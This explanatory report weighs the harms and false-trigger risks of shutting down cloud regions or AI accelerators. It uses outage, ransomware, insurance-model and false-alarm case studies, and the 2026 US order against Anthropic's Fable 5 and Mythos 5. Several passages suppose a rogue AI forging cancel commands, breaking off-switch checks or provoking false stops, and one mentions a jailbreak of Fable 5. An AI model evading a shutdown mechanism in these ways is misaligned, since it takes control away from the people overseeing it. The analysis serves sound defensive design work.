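|---|---|---|
| Bigtable (database) | Down until the zone recovered | Switched automatically where the other copies had room |
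| Cloud SQL (database) | Down | Switched at once unless shared storage had also failed; most of the rest recovered by 9 a.m., a few by 7 p.m. |
| AlloyDB (database) | Down, with the last main databases back at 4:28 p.m. | Switched up to 95 minutes late, and about 4 percent needed repair by hand |
| Memorystore (fast temporary storage) | Down | Switched, or kept running with fewer copies |
| Apigee X (traffic between programs) | Not offered this way | A few groups of machines failed for over 7 hours |

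Apigee X should have kept running when one zone lost power, because it keeps three copies of its data and needs only two. But a scheduling mistake had put two of the three copies in that zone. Customers had paid for protection they didn't have, and they couldn't easily have known it was missing.

Copies generally helped, but some customers who tried to switch found the other zones full. If three zones each have 100 machines and are 80 percent busy, losing one zone leaves 200 machines to do the work of 240, so a sixth of the work has nowhere to run. Losing two zones leaves 58 percent with nowhere to run. Google gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity, so those who had planned to rent spare machines on the day were most at risk of finding none.

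Keeping a copy in another region worked better in these local failures. AWS customers with database replicas outside Virginia could still use them, although the replicas fell behind. A copy in another region would have helped much less in Google's outage of June 2025, when the same faulty policy reached every region.

A backup with a second provider helps only if the two providers are actually independent. A company that used Google for its main systems and Cloudflare for its backup storage might have lost both that day. Providers don't report what happens to customers who switch to a competitor, so there is little evidence of how often switching works. It would certainly work less well if everyone tried it at once. AWS is larger than any of its rivals, so if an order closed all its regions, neither Microsoft nor Google would be likely to have enough spare machines for AWS's customers.

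Disabling every accelerator of one type would defeat both arrangements, because the hospital's second region and second provider would probably use the same chips. Moving an AI tool to a different type of chip can require rewriting and retesting its software, and other displaced customers would want those chips too. In each of the outages above, most of the world's accelerators kept working and engineers were free to use them.

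## Measured and modelled harm from large computer outages

The computer failure whose effect on hospitals researchers have measured most widely began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The update made more than 8 million Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

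### The CrowdStrike update

The update was a data file specifying which suspicious behavior Falcon should detect. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the file format, which allowed for 21 inputs, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value there, which made Falcon read past the end of its list and crash. Windows crashed too, because part of Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

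CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once, and has since begun releasing such files in stages. Technicians could not repair the crashed machines over the internet and had to fix each one by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were online after five days and about 99 percent after ten. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back online was lower.

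### What it did to hospitals

A research group at the University of California, San Diego, was already monitoring hospitals' internet connections for cyberattacks when the CrowdStrike outage began. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's two automatic checks. Every three hours, the group tested which of a hospital's internet addresses responded. Every two and a half hours, it tested the connections through which outside programs request patient records. It looked for departures from the pattern of the previous two weeks.

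Of the 2,232 US hospitals with data, 759 (34 percent) showed a disruption just after the update. Record connections failed 128 times on July 19, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before, so coincidence can't explain most of the disruption.

The researchers then tried to identify each of the 1,098 services that had stopped responding. They judged that 239 (22 percent) directly concerned patients, including portals for reading records, systems for viewing scans, and fetal monitors. Another 169 helped run the hospital, such as staff schedules, and 58 supported research. A further 631 were either irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

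Most of the disruption was short. About 58 percent of the affected hospitals recovered within 6 hours, while 8 percent took more than 48. (The paper calls the first group services and the second hospitals, but both percentages match the 553 hospitals that the address checks flagged.)

No clinician confirmed any of these failures, and the study did not measure whether patients came to harm. A hospital whose bedside computers had all crashed might have looked normal from outside if its public servers still responded. The method is also worse at detecting the services that hospitals rent in the cloud, which a regional shutdown would stop. The study counted two standard deviations from normal as a disruption, and some hospitals would have crossed that threshold on any day.

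### Patients during ransomware attacks

Evidence about effects on patients comes mainly from attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until it pays. These interruptions last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, cites averages of $10 million in costs and more than 24 days on emergency procedures for a hospital after a successful attack.

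Some of the harm falls on other hospitals, because ambulances and patients go there instead. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* studies this effect. A second study, by Pham and colleagues, found that at hospitals near one under attack, the share of patients who survived a cardiac arrest outside the hospital with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. This is the most alarming result in the review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*.

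A fall that large is probably not all chance, but its true size is very uncertain because a few hospitals see few such patients. If the 4.5 percent were one survivor out of 22, for example, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 23 percent. The 40 percent would also have a wide interval. The comparison is between two periods at the same hospitals, so anything else that changed during the attack could also have contributed.

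Comparing death rates at attacked hospitals with those at other hospitals over the same period can mislead, because the two groups differ. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that the 163 US hospitals attacked between 2016 and 2021 had average operating revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for the other 4,368. Larger hospitals may treat sicker patients, so their death rates could differ even without an attack. It is better to compare the change in death rates at attacked hospitals with the change at similar hospitals elsewhere. Neighboring hospitals are a poor choice because the attack harms their patients too, which makes its effect look smaller. That rules out many hospitals, since 72 of the country's 306 hospital referral regions contained at least one attacked hospital.

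WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 80 hospitals of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital activity during the attack week with a baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients per day and 4 percent fewer emergency patients. Total activity across all NHS hospital organizations did not change significantly, possibly because uninfected hospitals took in patients whom the infected ones could not.

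*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study mainly about sharing records, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored 7.3 points higher on a mortality index for 2017 (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). The attack is unlikely to explain this difference. More likely, the infected hospitals already differed from the rest, for instance by having less money for both computers and staff. On such indexes, 100 usually stands for the expected number of deaths. If so, 7.3 points is almost four extra weeks of deaths in a year. For the attack to have caused these deaths within the week it happened, deaths would have had to reach nearly five times their normal level while admissions fell by 6 percent.

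These studies give good reason to expect deaths among patients who need treatment within minutes, such as those with strokes and cardiac arrests. But anyone estimating the harm from a shutdown would need a dependable number of deaths per day without computers, and the studies don't provide one.

### Insured losses, lost sales and lost output

Estimates in money are easier to find, but they measure different kinds of loss. Suppose a failed payment system costs a shop $100,000 in sales. Customers return the next day and make half of those purchases. They spend another $30,000 at rival shops and never make the remaining $20,000 of purchases. The shop has lost $50,000 in sales, but the economy has lost at most $20,000 of output, because rivals made the other $30,000 of sales. The insured loss is whatever the shop's insurer pays, which may be nothing.

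If a mass shutdown also stopped the rival shops' payment systems, customers could not spend the $30,000 there, and the economy's loss would rise toward $50,000. None of the three measures includes harm from delayed ambulances.

Most published figures for recent outages are insured losses, because insurers pay for the research. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured loss from the AWS outage of October 2025 at between $38 million and $581 million. The outage disrupted about 70,000 organizations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025), so the insured loss averages about $540 to $8,300 per organization.

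Two modeling firms also gave very different estimates of insured losses from Microsoft's November 2026 outage, according to Lebanon24's *تعطل مايكروسوفت 365 في أكثر من 70 دولة.. كم بلغت الخسائر؟*. CyberCube expected losses below $100 million, with a cautious upper limit of $350 million, while Kovrr's preliminary estimate was that they could reach $700 million. CyberCube gave a low figure partly because companies had used other ways to communicate and had not reported large losses of revenue.

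Small differences in assumptions can produce gaps like these. Business interruption insurance usually has a waiting period, often 8 to 24 hours, during which the insurer pays nothing. If a company loses $10,000 an hour in a 14-hour outage, the insurer owes $60,000 with an 8-hour waiting period, $20,000 with a 12-hour one, and nothing with a 24-hour one. Two analysts at the risk modeling firm Moody's describe the AWS outage as lasting about 14 hours (Mican, in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*) and 15 hours (Uddagiri, in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*). With a 12-hour waiting period, the extra hour would raise this company's payment from $20,000 to $30,000.

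Modelers also have to guess how many policies cover the event. A technical failure with no attacker may fall outside a standard cyber policy, as Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims* explains. The customer may have no policy, or the cloud provider may reimburse part of the loss. The insured loss can therefore be low even when the total loss is high, as Al Bayan's *الخسائر المؤمن عليها جراء تعطل مايكروسوفت 365 تقل عن 100 مليون دولار* points out about the Microsoft outage.

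A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped its production lines for five weeks. Uddagiri reports that Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades such events, estimated the financial impact at about £1.9 billion ($2.58 billion), or roughly £54 million a day. That estimate includes losses insurers would never pay, so it is not directly comparable with CyberCube's.

### A leading cloud provider out for days

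No leading cloud provider has gone down completely for several days, so estimates of that loss come from models. The best-documented is Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide's *Cloud Down* (2018), by the London insurance market and a firm that models catastrophes. It covers 12.4 million US businesses and assumes that one provider fails in every region at once. The calculation has four steps:

1. Identify the businesses that use the provider, from data on each company where it exists and from market shares where it doesn't.
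2. Estimate each business's daily loss as its daily revenue, times the share of revenue in its industry that comes from electronic orders, times its gross profit ratio (the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods).
3. Reduce the loss by 30 to 50 percent once the business has a backup working. Half of the companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue manage this within a week, and 80 percent of the larger ones.
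4. After the cloud returns, let the remaining loss shrink to zero over one to seven days.

For example, a company might lose $1 a day in a cloud outage until it starts a backup after two days, which cuts the loss by 40 percent. Cloud service returns after five days, and the company needs one more day to recover. It loses $2 before the backup starts, $1.80 over the next three days and $0.30 on the last day, for a total of $4.10.

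The table gives the results for the largest provider, which the report does not name. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in parentheses, and the insured losses assume an 8-hour waiting period.

| Time until customers' service returns | Loss to businesses | Insured part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 day | $5.9 billion (3.7 to 10.5) | $1.1 billion (0.6 to 2.0) |
| 3 to 6 days | $14.7 billion (11.3 to 19.0) | $2.8 billion (2.1 to 3.5) |
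| 5.5 to 11 days | $23.8 billion (18.6 to 29.7) | $4.2 billion (3.4 to 5.1) |

In the middle scenario, insurers would pay about 19 percent of the loss. An official who estimated the cost of a shutdown from insured losses alone would therefore leave out most of the damage to business, and might shut down a region too readily.

Even for an outage of a day or less, the modelled insured loss is about twice the top of CyberCube's range for the real AWS outage. This is probably mainly because the model assumes that everything the provider runs goes down, whereas the AWS failure was mostly in one region and spared machines already running there. The difference would be larger if the model reflected the growth in businesses' use of the cloud since 2018.

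The confidence intervals make the results look more certain than they are. They cover random variation and some doubt about the inputs, such as how fast companies recover, but not the possibility that the method is wrong. The largest doubt is about electronic orders. Manufacturers receive about 61 percent of their sales this way, so the model assigns them $8.6 billion of the $14.7 billion in losses. But a factory with a week of orders in hand may keep working without the cloud, and the model assumes it has only 12 hours of stock. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide also had little history to check the model against. They counted 74 outages in data on four providers from 2009 to 2015. Of these, 12 lasted half a day or more, and the longest lasted 3.5 days.

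The results group health care with farming, construction, government, utilities and several other industries, which together lose $31.5 million, or 0.2 percent of the total. Hospitals take few electronic orders, so the method assigns them small losses. The model is useful for an insurer, but it can't show whether a shutdown is safe.

### How far outages can stand in for a mass shutdown

Closing whole cloud regions would probably do more harm than these outages did, because so much else kept working during them. Two-thirds of the hospitals that Tully and colleagues could check showed no disruption from the CrowdStrike update, so ambulances could go to those. During WannaCry, uninfected NHS hospitals could take patients from infected ones. If a shutdown made records unavailable at every hospital in a city, neighboring emergency departments would be disrupted too. The cardiac arrest study suggests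 that patients suffer even when only one department is disrupted.

In the real outages, repair also started at once, and nobody had to prove that a machine was free of a rogue AI before switching it on. A mass shutdown would add the wait for that proof to the hours of ordinary recovery, so the ransomware average of more than 24 days may be a better guide to its length than the CrowdStrike average of a few hours.

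The Lloyd's model leaves out simultaneous failures of several providers, so its companies can still switch to another cloud. Taking away every backup would raise large companies' modelled losses by less than half, because backups save at most 80 percent of these companies an average of 40 percent of their losses, or 32 percent overall. The increase is this small because the model caps each company's daily loss at its normal gross profit from electronic orders. It can't represent a pharmacy that can't get medicine because the wholesaler, the delivery firm and the bank have all stopped.

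The same outages probably overstate the harm from a shutdown limited to accelerators. CrowdStrike's update crashed ordinary Windows computers, including some that hospital staff used to read records. Ransomware locks a hospital's own files and may force it to rebuild its network. Cutting off accelerators would neither crash those computers nor lock those files, and the hospital in the stroke example would keep its records. The $14.7 billion estimate likewise assumes that databases, websites and order systems all stop.

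Scaling that estimate down by AI's share of cloud spending would not correct it, because spending is a poor measure of dependence. The estimate would also need to cover businesses that now route customer service or ordering through AI models, since few did this when Lloyd's published its figures. An accelerator shutdown of several days has never happened, and ordinary outages don't show which losses are due to AI.

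The understatement matters more for decisions. Officials can discount the figures if they know they are closing only accelerators, but if they are closing several regions they can't tell how much to add, because there is no measured case in which the spare capacity was gone too.

### Why twice the time can do more than twice the harm

Figures from short outages can also understate the harm of longer ones, because backups run out. As an invented example, suppose a hospital can work on paper for two days by calling in extra staff, with 1 unit of harm per day. After that, the staff are exhausted and the printed medicine lists are out of date, and the harm rises to 5 units per day. A two-day shutdown does 2 units of harm. A four-day shutdown does 2 units in the first two days and 10 in the next two, for a total of 12, so doubling the length of the shutdown multiplies the harm by six.

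The exact multiple depends on the invented numbers, but the result holds more generally. Suppose each day of a shutdown does a fixed amount of harm while the backup lasts and a larger fixed amount afterwards. Doubling the length of the shutdown then more than doubles the total harm whenever the longer shutdown outlasts the backup.

In the Lloyd's model, by contrast, losses mostly grow more slowly than the length of the outage. Between its two longer scenarios, the average time without service grows by 83 percent, from 4.5 to 8.25 days, but the loss grows by only 61 percent. The model assumes that backups start working during the outage and then last indefinitely. It also adds the same fixed recovery period to every outage after the cloud returns, which raises the loss per day of outage most for short outages. The exception arises because manufacturers have 12 hours of stock. A manufacturer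 loses nothing during a half-day cloud outage, but loses half a day's profit during a full-day outage.

Harm from an outage may ease or worsen over time, depending on the organization. An office that has never planned for an outage may do worst on the first day, then improve as its staff improvise. A hospital with a rehearsed paper system may do well on the first day but badly by the fifth. Studies of long ransomware attacks could settle which pattern is more common if they reported harm day by day. Without such data, an official considering whether to extend a two-day shutdown should ask each hospital how long its paper system will last, rather than assume that the next two days will be like the first two.

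## Accidental and forged shutdown signals in other systems

No off-switch for computing has been in use long enough to have misfired, so the nearest evidence about false triggers comes from other systems that have a remote stop, a way to revoke permission or a public alarm. In the six cases below, the mechanism did roughly what its designers had built it to do, but there was no real emergency. (The CrowdStrike update doesn't qualify, because it crashed computers through a bug and not through any feature meant to stop them.)

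### A server that gave the wrong answer

Windows Genuine Advantage was a Microsoft program that checked online whether a copy of Windows was legitimate and turned off some features if it wasn't. That makes it one of the closest precedents for a chip license.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2007, someone at Microsoft accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that those servers had not yet received a related upgrade to the encryption of product keys, so they rejected genuine copies of Windows. Engineers reversed the change within half an hour. This fixed activation, the check on a new installation, but validation, the later check on copies already in use, kept failing. Microsoft had no monitoring that would have shown this, and found out from forum posts and calls to customer support.

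The fault lasted 19 hours and 45 minutes and affected fewer than 12,000 computers, according to Microsoft's *Update on validation issues*. Those computers kept working but lost some visual effects and optional updates, and their security program removed only the most severe threats. After Microsoft repaired the servers, each owner still had to validate Windows again to restore the lost features.

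Microsoft had prepared for server failure by having a computer treat its copy of Windows as genuine if it couldn't reach the servers. That protection didn't help here because the servers were running but giving wrong answers. A reader who commented on Microsoft's explanation asked why the company hadn't disconnected the servers during the repair, so that every copy would pass. That was a good idea for a fail-open system, but it wouldn't help with a fail-closed chip license. The chip would stop when its license ran out, whether the server wrongly refused it or didn't answer.

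A chip that renewed its week-long license early would have kept working through 20 hours of wrong refusals. But if a revocation list took effect immediately, a mistaken entry would shut the chip down right away.

Microsoft said it would add checkpoints before changes to live servers and monitoring that raises an alert sooner. The missing safeguards were therefore a firm separation between test and live systems and a quick way to cancel the error. Another commenter, a software developer in Germany, had believed the server's message and accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his license key. He spent two hours on the phone and online without reaching anyone who knew about the fault. A cloud customer whose chips stopped without explanation might also suspect a thief or an intruder before the licensing authority.

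### An expiry date inside phone networks

On December 6, 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed within minutes of one another. Ericsson, which makes network equipment, had built a digital certificate into the software of a switch that tracks phones and manages their connections. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) identifies the expired certificate as the main cause. The certificate expired in Britain at 4:30 a.m., and the Japanese phone company SoftBank detected the failure nine minutes later.

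In slides for Japan's communications ministry, SoftBank described how a safety feature interrupted service after a certificate expired. The switch had a program that monitored its health, partly through an encrypted connection that relied on the certificate. When the certificate expired, the monitoring failed, and the switch registered this as a system fault and restarted. The expired certificate would not by itself have prevented the switch from connecting calls.

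SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that all of its Ericsson packet switches failed, in Tokyo and Osaka. The two centers were supposed to back each other up, but they ran the same software. The failure affected about 30.6 million lines for 4 hours and 25 minutes. Customers' phones switched to the older 3G network and overloaded it. Japan's communications ministry (総務省) noted in a letter of guidance to SoftBank, *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応及び報告について(指導)* (2019), that the accident involved a voice service that carries emergency calls.

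SoftBank's engineers needed 2 hours and 15 minutes, about half the outage, to trace the fault to the switches. Many alarms had come from the transmission equipment, and the engineers first disconnected some of it, but this didn't help. They then returned to an older version of the software, which contained no certificate.

The UK communications regulator Ofcom reports in *O2 network outage* (2019) that an outage at the British operator O2 lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of its direct customers. O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took around 12 hours. Engineers then restored service in phases to avoid overloading the network. Computer Weekly reported that the outage also affected Transport for London and some NHS trusts that used O2's network.

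Computer Weekly also wrote that the failure could have been avoided very easily. That is a fair criticism of Ericsson, but Ofcom found that O2 could not feasibly have done more. Ericsson had not told O2 about the built-in certificate, and O2's tests were not designed to find one. SoftBank couldn't see the expiry date either. Introducing the software gradually did not help SoftBank, which ran the old and new versions side by side for about six weeks in spring 2018. The new version worked normally until December. A staged rollout catches faults that appear soon after installation, but every copy of this software had the same expiry date.

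A compute off-switch could easily have the same weakness in the certificates on its licensing servers. A licensing authority might adopt remedies like SoftBank's. The company checked the expiry dates in its live equipment and started testing new software with the clock set ahead. It also planned to add network switches from a second manufacturer, and to have its switches keep running and send a warning when a fault didn't affect service. That last remedy is harder to copy, because if chips kept running when the off-switch's checks failed, a rogue AI could keep its chips running by breaking the checks.

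### Stop signals that anyone could send

Polish trains carry radios that apply the brakes when they receive a particular sequence of tones, called radio-stop. Any railway worker who sees an obstruction can halt every train within range. The radios don't check who sent the signal, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can do the same.

In late August 2023, several people sent false stop signals to trains in Poland. On the night of August 25 to 26, the signals stopped more than 20 trains around Szczecin, and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More trains were stopped on August 27 on the line between Warsaw and Białystok. Police in Białystok arrested two men that day, one of them a serving police officer, as *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports. The stops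 continued after the arrests, and by 1 p.m. on August 29, false signals had stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions (TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*).

Many news reports called the August stops a cyberattack. Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads an association of Polish security officers, disagreed. He said in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that the railway recorded several hundred misuses of the radio signal in an ordinary year and had long treated them as hooliganism. He also said that staff who watch computer networks for intruders couldn't have detected the signals, because they travel by radio straight to the locomotive. Chip licensing could have the same problem, so each backup route for delivering licenses needs the same signature check as the main one.

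The railway did have a form of quick cancellation. Its president, Ireneusz Merchel, said that the dispatcher and the driver contacted each other immediately to check whether the signal was real, and that if it wasn't, trains moved again within minutes (Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*). The hours of disruption near Szczecin suggest that the process wasn't always that quick.

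Adding authentication afterwards was slow and expensive. Merchel put the cost of replacing analog radios with digital ones at about 200 million zloty, roughly $50 million, most of it for the train companies (Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*). At one point the train companies still had 42 percent of their devices to replace. In November 2023 the railway was required to resolve the problem as quickly as possible, according to Poland's infrastructure ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Yet for more than a year from March 2024, a man in Wrocław used radio-stop to halt trains on the city's bridges. Five agencies worked together to find him and caught him in the act in April 2025 (ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* (2025)).

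Officials also disagreed about how dangerous false stops were. The railway said in 2023 that passengers had been in no danger, while ABW, Poland's internal security agency, said the stops in Wrocław had risked a large-scale disaster. A stopped train is usually safer than a moving one, but that may depend on where it stops.

Dallas had a similar weakness in its outdoor warning sirens. Starting shortly before midnight on April 7, 2017, all 156 of them went off repeatedly for more than an hour and a half. Residents made more than 4,400 emergency calls that night, so people with real emergencies had to wait longer for an answer. City officials concluded that someone had imitated the radio signal that controlled the sirens, and the city later added encryption. Staff could stop the sirens only by shutting down the whole system, which left Dallas without sirens until they restored it.

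A chip that checks signatures would not have these weaknesses unless someone stole the key, but orders given to people might. If an official can phone a data center's night staff and tell them to cut the power, an impostor might be able to as well, unless the staff call back on a known number or ask for a code. Dallas also suggests that a rogue AI could attack less directly, by setting off false stops repeatedly, which might lead the authorities to disconnect the stop mechanism themselves.

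### A drill that one officer took for an attack

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The state's emergency agency sent a correction to phones 38 minutes later.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, investigated and found that a night supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill during the change of shift. The day supervisor knew about the drill but thought it was for the departing shift, so nobody was properly supervising the arriving one. The night supervisor phoned the day staff, pretending to be from the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but in between it said that this was not a drill. One warning officer said he heard "not a drill" but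 not "exercise", and believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert in the software and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt.

Authentication couldn't have prevented this, because the officer was authorized to send the alert. A second approval probably would have, since his colleagues in the room had understood that it was a drill. The on-screen confirmation prompt was a poor substitute because it guards against accidental clicks, and the officer meant to send the alert. The agency also used the same software for tests and real alerts, with only a menu choice separating them.

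The correction took so long because the agency had no template for one and no plan for who should issue it. Within three minutes of the alert, Pacific Command had confirmed that there was no launch, and a few minutes later the agency stopped the alert from going to any more phones. But canceling it didn't send an all-clear to people who had already received it. Staff discussed which type of message they could use, consulted the federal emergency agency, and then wrote the text. Meanwhile, so many people were calling that some couldn't get through. At 8:20 the agency posted on social media that there was no threat. The governor had learned at 8:09 that the alert was false but didn't post until 8:24, and he later admitted that he had not known his Twitter login.

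Hawaii's false missile alert is the case most like a mistaken order to close a cloud region. Such an order would also need drills, since staff who had never practiced it might fail in a real emergency. A drill on the live system risks a real shutdown, but a drill on a separate copy doesn't prove that the live one works. Hawaii afterwards required two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance. Both measures would be sensible for a compute off-switch, but the cancellation message would achieve less. An all-clear ends a false missile alert almost completely, whereas the outage at Google's London site continued for nearly five hours after power returned.

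### A revocation rule with a 24-hour deadline

DigiCert issues certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Before issuing one, it checks that the customer controls the web address. In one version of this check, the customer adds a random code from DigiCert to the address's entry in the domain name system. The rules required an underscore in front of the code. Some services let any user create a name under their address, but usually not one that begins with an underscore, so the underscore makes it harder for a user to pose as the owner.

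In July 2024 DigiCert found that one of its systems had been leaving a required underscore out of some DNS records used to verify control of domains since 2019. The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, and industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them. Nobody was known to have exploited the error, and the chance that anyone had was very small.

Replacing a certificate takes minutes on an ordinary website, but it can take days in a hospital or phone network where staff have to update many devices by hand and test each one. Some operators of critical systems told DigiCert that they couldn't finish in time without interrupting service. Alegeus, which handles health benefit payments, obtained a temporary court order to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances until August 3, about five days after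 its announcement.

It is debatable whether this was a false trigger. The certificates did break the rule, which by design applies whether or not a particular error is dangerous. If the rule exempted harmless errors, every company that issues certificates would have a reason to call its own errors harmless, and customers would have less reason to prepare for quick replacement. But on those July days, the likely harm from revoking a hospital's certificate was greater than that from leaving it in place for the rest of the week.

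The missing safeguard was a staged schedule that took account of the risk. A licensing authority for chips would face the same conflict if it found a flaw in how it had issued licenses. A strict deadline would shut down computers at hospitals that were slow to update, while a flexible one would invite everyone to ask for a delay, possibly including a firm whose systems a rogue AI controlled. DigiCert's customers could at least read the announcement and object, but a command sent directly to chips would leave no time for that.

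### Which safeguards would have helped

The table shows whether each safeguard would probably have prevented the false trigger or greatly reduced its harm. The entries are judgments based on the causes described above.

| Case | Authentication | Second approval | Separate test channel | Staged rollout | Quick cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft validation | No | Yes, for the change of code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
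| Ericsson certificate | No | No | Only with the clock set ahead | No, but staggered expiry dates would | Yes |
| Polish radio-stop | Yes | Yes, but it would slow real stops | No | No | Partly in place |
| Dallas sirens | Yes | Possibly | No | No | Yes |
| Hawaii missile alert | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DigiCert revocation | No | No | No | Yes | No, because customers needed new certificates |

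Designs for chip off-switches focus mostly on authentication, which would have helped only in the two forgeries. In the other four cases, the signal or refusal came from a legitimate source. Quick cancellation would have helped in more cases than any other safeguard, and unlike a second approval, it doesn't delay a real shutdown. But a rogue AI could try to forge a cancel command, so the command would have to be signed, perhaps by several parties, which would slow cancellation.

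Cancellation also requires someone to notice the error. Microsoft found out from its users, and SoftBank's engineers first suspected the wrong equipment. In Hawaii, officials knew within minutes that the alert was false but had no quick way to announce it. An authority that closed a cloud region by mistake might have all three problems, particularly if its own staff relied on that region to communicate.

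### Why the cases don't give a false-trigger rate

These six cases were chosen because they are false triggers. A stop system that has worked correctly for 30 years rarely makes the news, and an operator that corrects a small error may never publish a report. The list therefore can't show how often stop systems fail, or whether forgeries are more common than accidents.

The figure of several hundred misuses a year for Polish radio-stop counts only false signals, so it cannot by itself give an error rate. Calculating a rate also requires the number of correct activations or of opportunities for error. If there were 400 misuses a year and railway workers also sent 400 real signals, half of all stops would be false. With 40 real signals the false share would be 91 percent, and with 40,000 it would be 1 percent.

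Microsoft said that about one in five of 300 million scanned copies of Windows XP had failed validation, and that only a "fraction of a percent" of those 60 million were genuine, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft defends WGA*. If the fraction was half a percent, the program wrongly rejected 300,000 genuine copies. That would be one in 200 of the rejected copies and, assuming that every copy that passed was genuine, about one in 800 of all genuine copies. An official deciding whether to believe an alarm needs the first rate, while a hospital estimating how often it will be shut down by mistake needs the second. Microsoft declined to explain its figure, which may have left out owners who gave up or bought a new license without complaining. The August 2007 failure has no such rate because Microsoft published the number of computers affected but not how many had tried to validate.

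Even a complete record gives only a rough estimate of how often a rare event happens. Suppose a stop system has run for ten years with one false trigger. If such errors occur independently at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about once in 400 years to more than once every two years. The estimate would be even worse if the system had been chosen because it had misfired, since that rules out a count of zero.

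A compute off-switch would also differ from these systems in ways that change the rate of false triggers. Many people can buy a radio that stops a Polish train, and some stop trains for fun, while stealing a well-protected signing key takes far more skill. But an attacker has much more to gain from stopping a cloud region than a train. These cases show that an expired date, a test that reaches the live system or an honest misunderstanding can set off a mechanism that is otherwise working. Designers can't assume that competent organizations would prevent these errors.

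## Cut-off orders that reached more people than intended

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its AI models, and by that night Americans had lost access too. Unlike the false alerts and expired certificates above, the order and Anthropic's compliance were both deliberate. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) calls the order Washington's first use of export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

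### Five hours from letter to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

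Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of that Friday. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

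The order required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). It also covered "deemed exports", which occur when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, so the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

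Other companies also had to act, because some customers reached the models through them. AWS removed both models for all users in every region at Anthropic's request and told customers that all other models still worked, according to its notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

Officials may not have minded that the order affected more people than it named. Before sending the letter, they had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether. Some of them may have wanted a complete shutdown and used export law because it was the closest legal power they had, though it covered only foreigners' access. The order still named only foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no way to carry it out as written.

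### The reason for the order and Anthropic's reply

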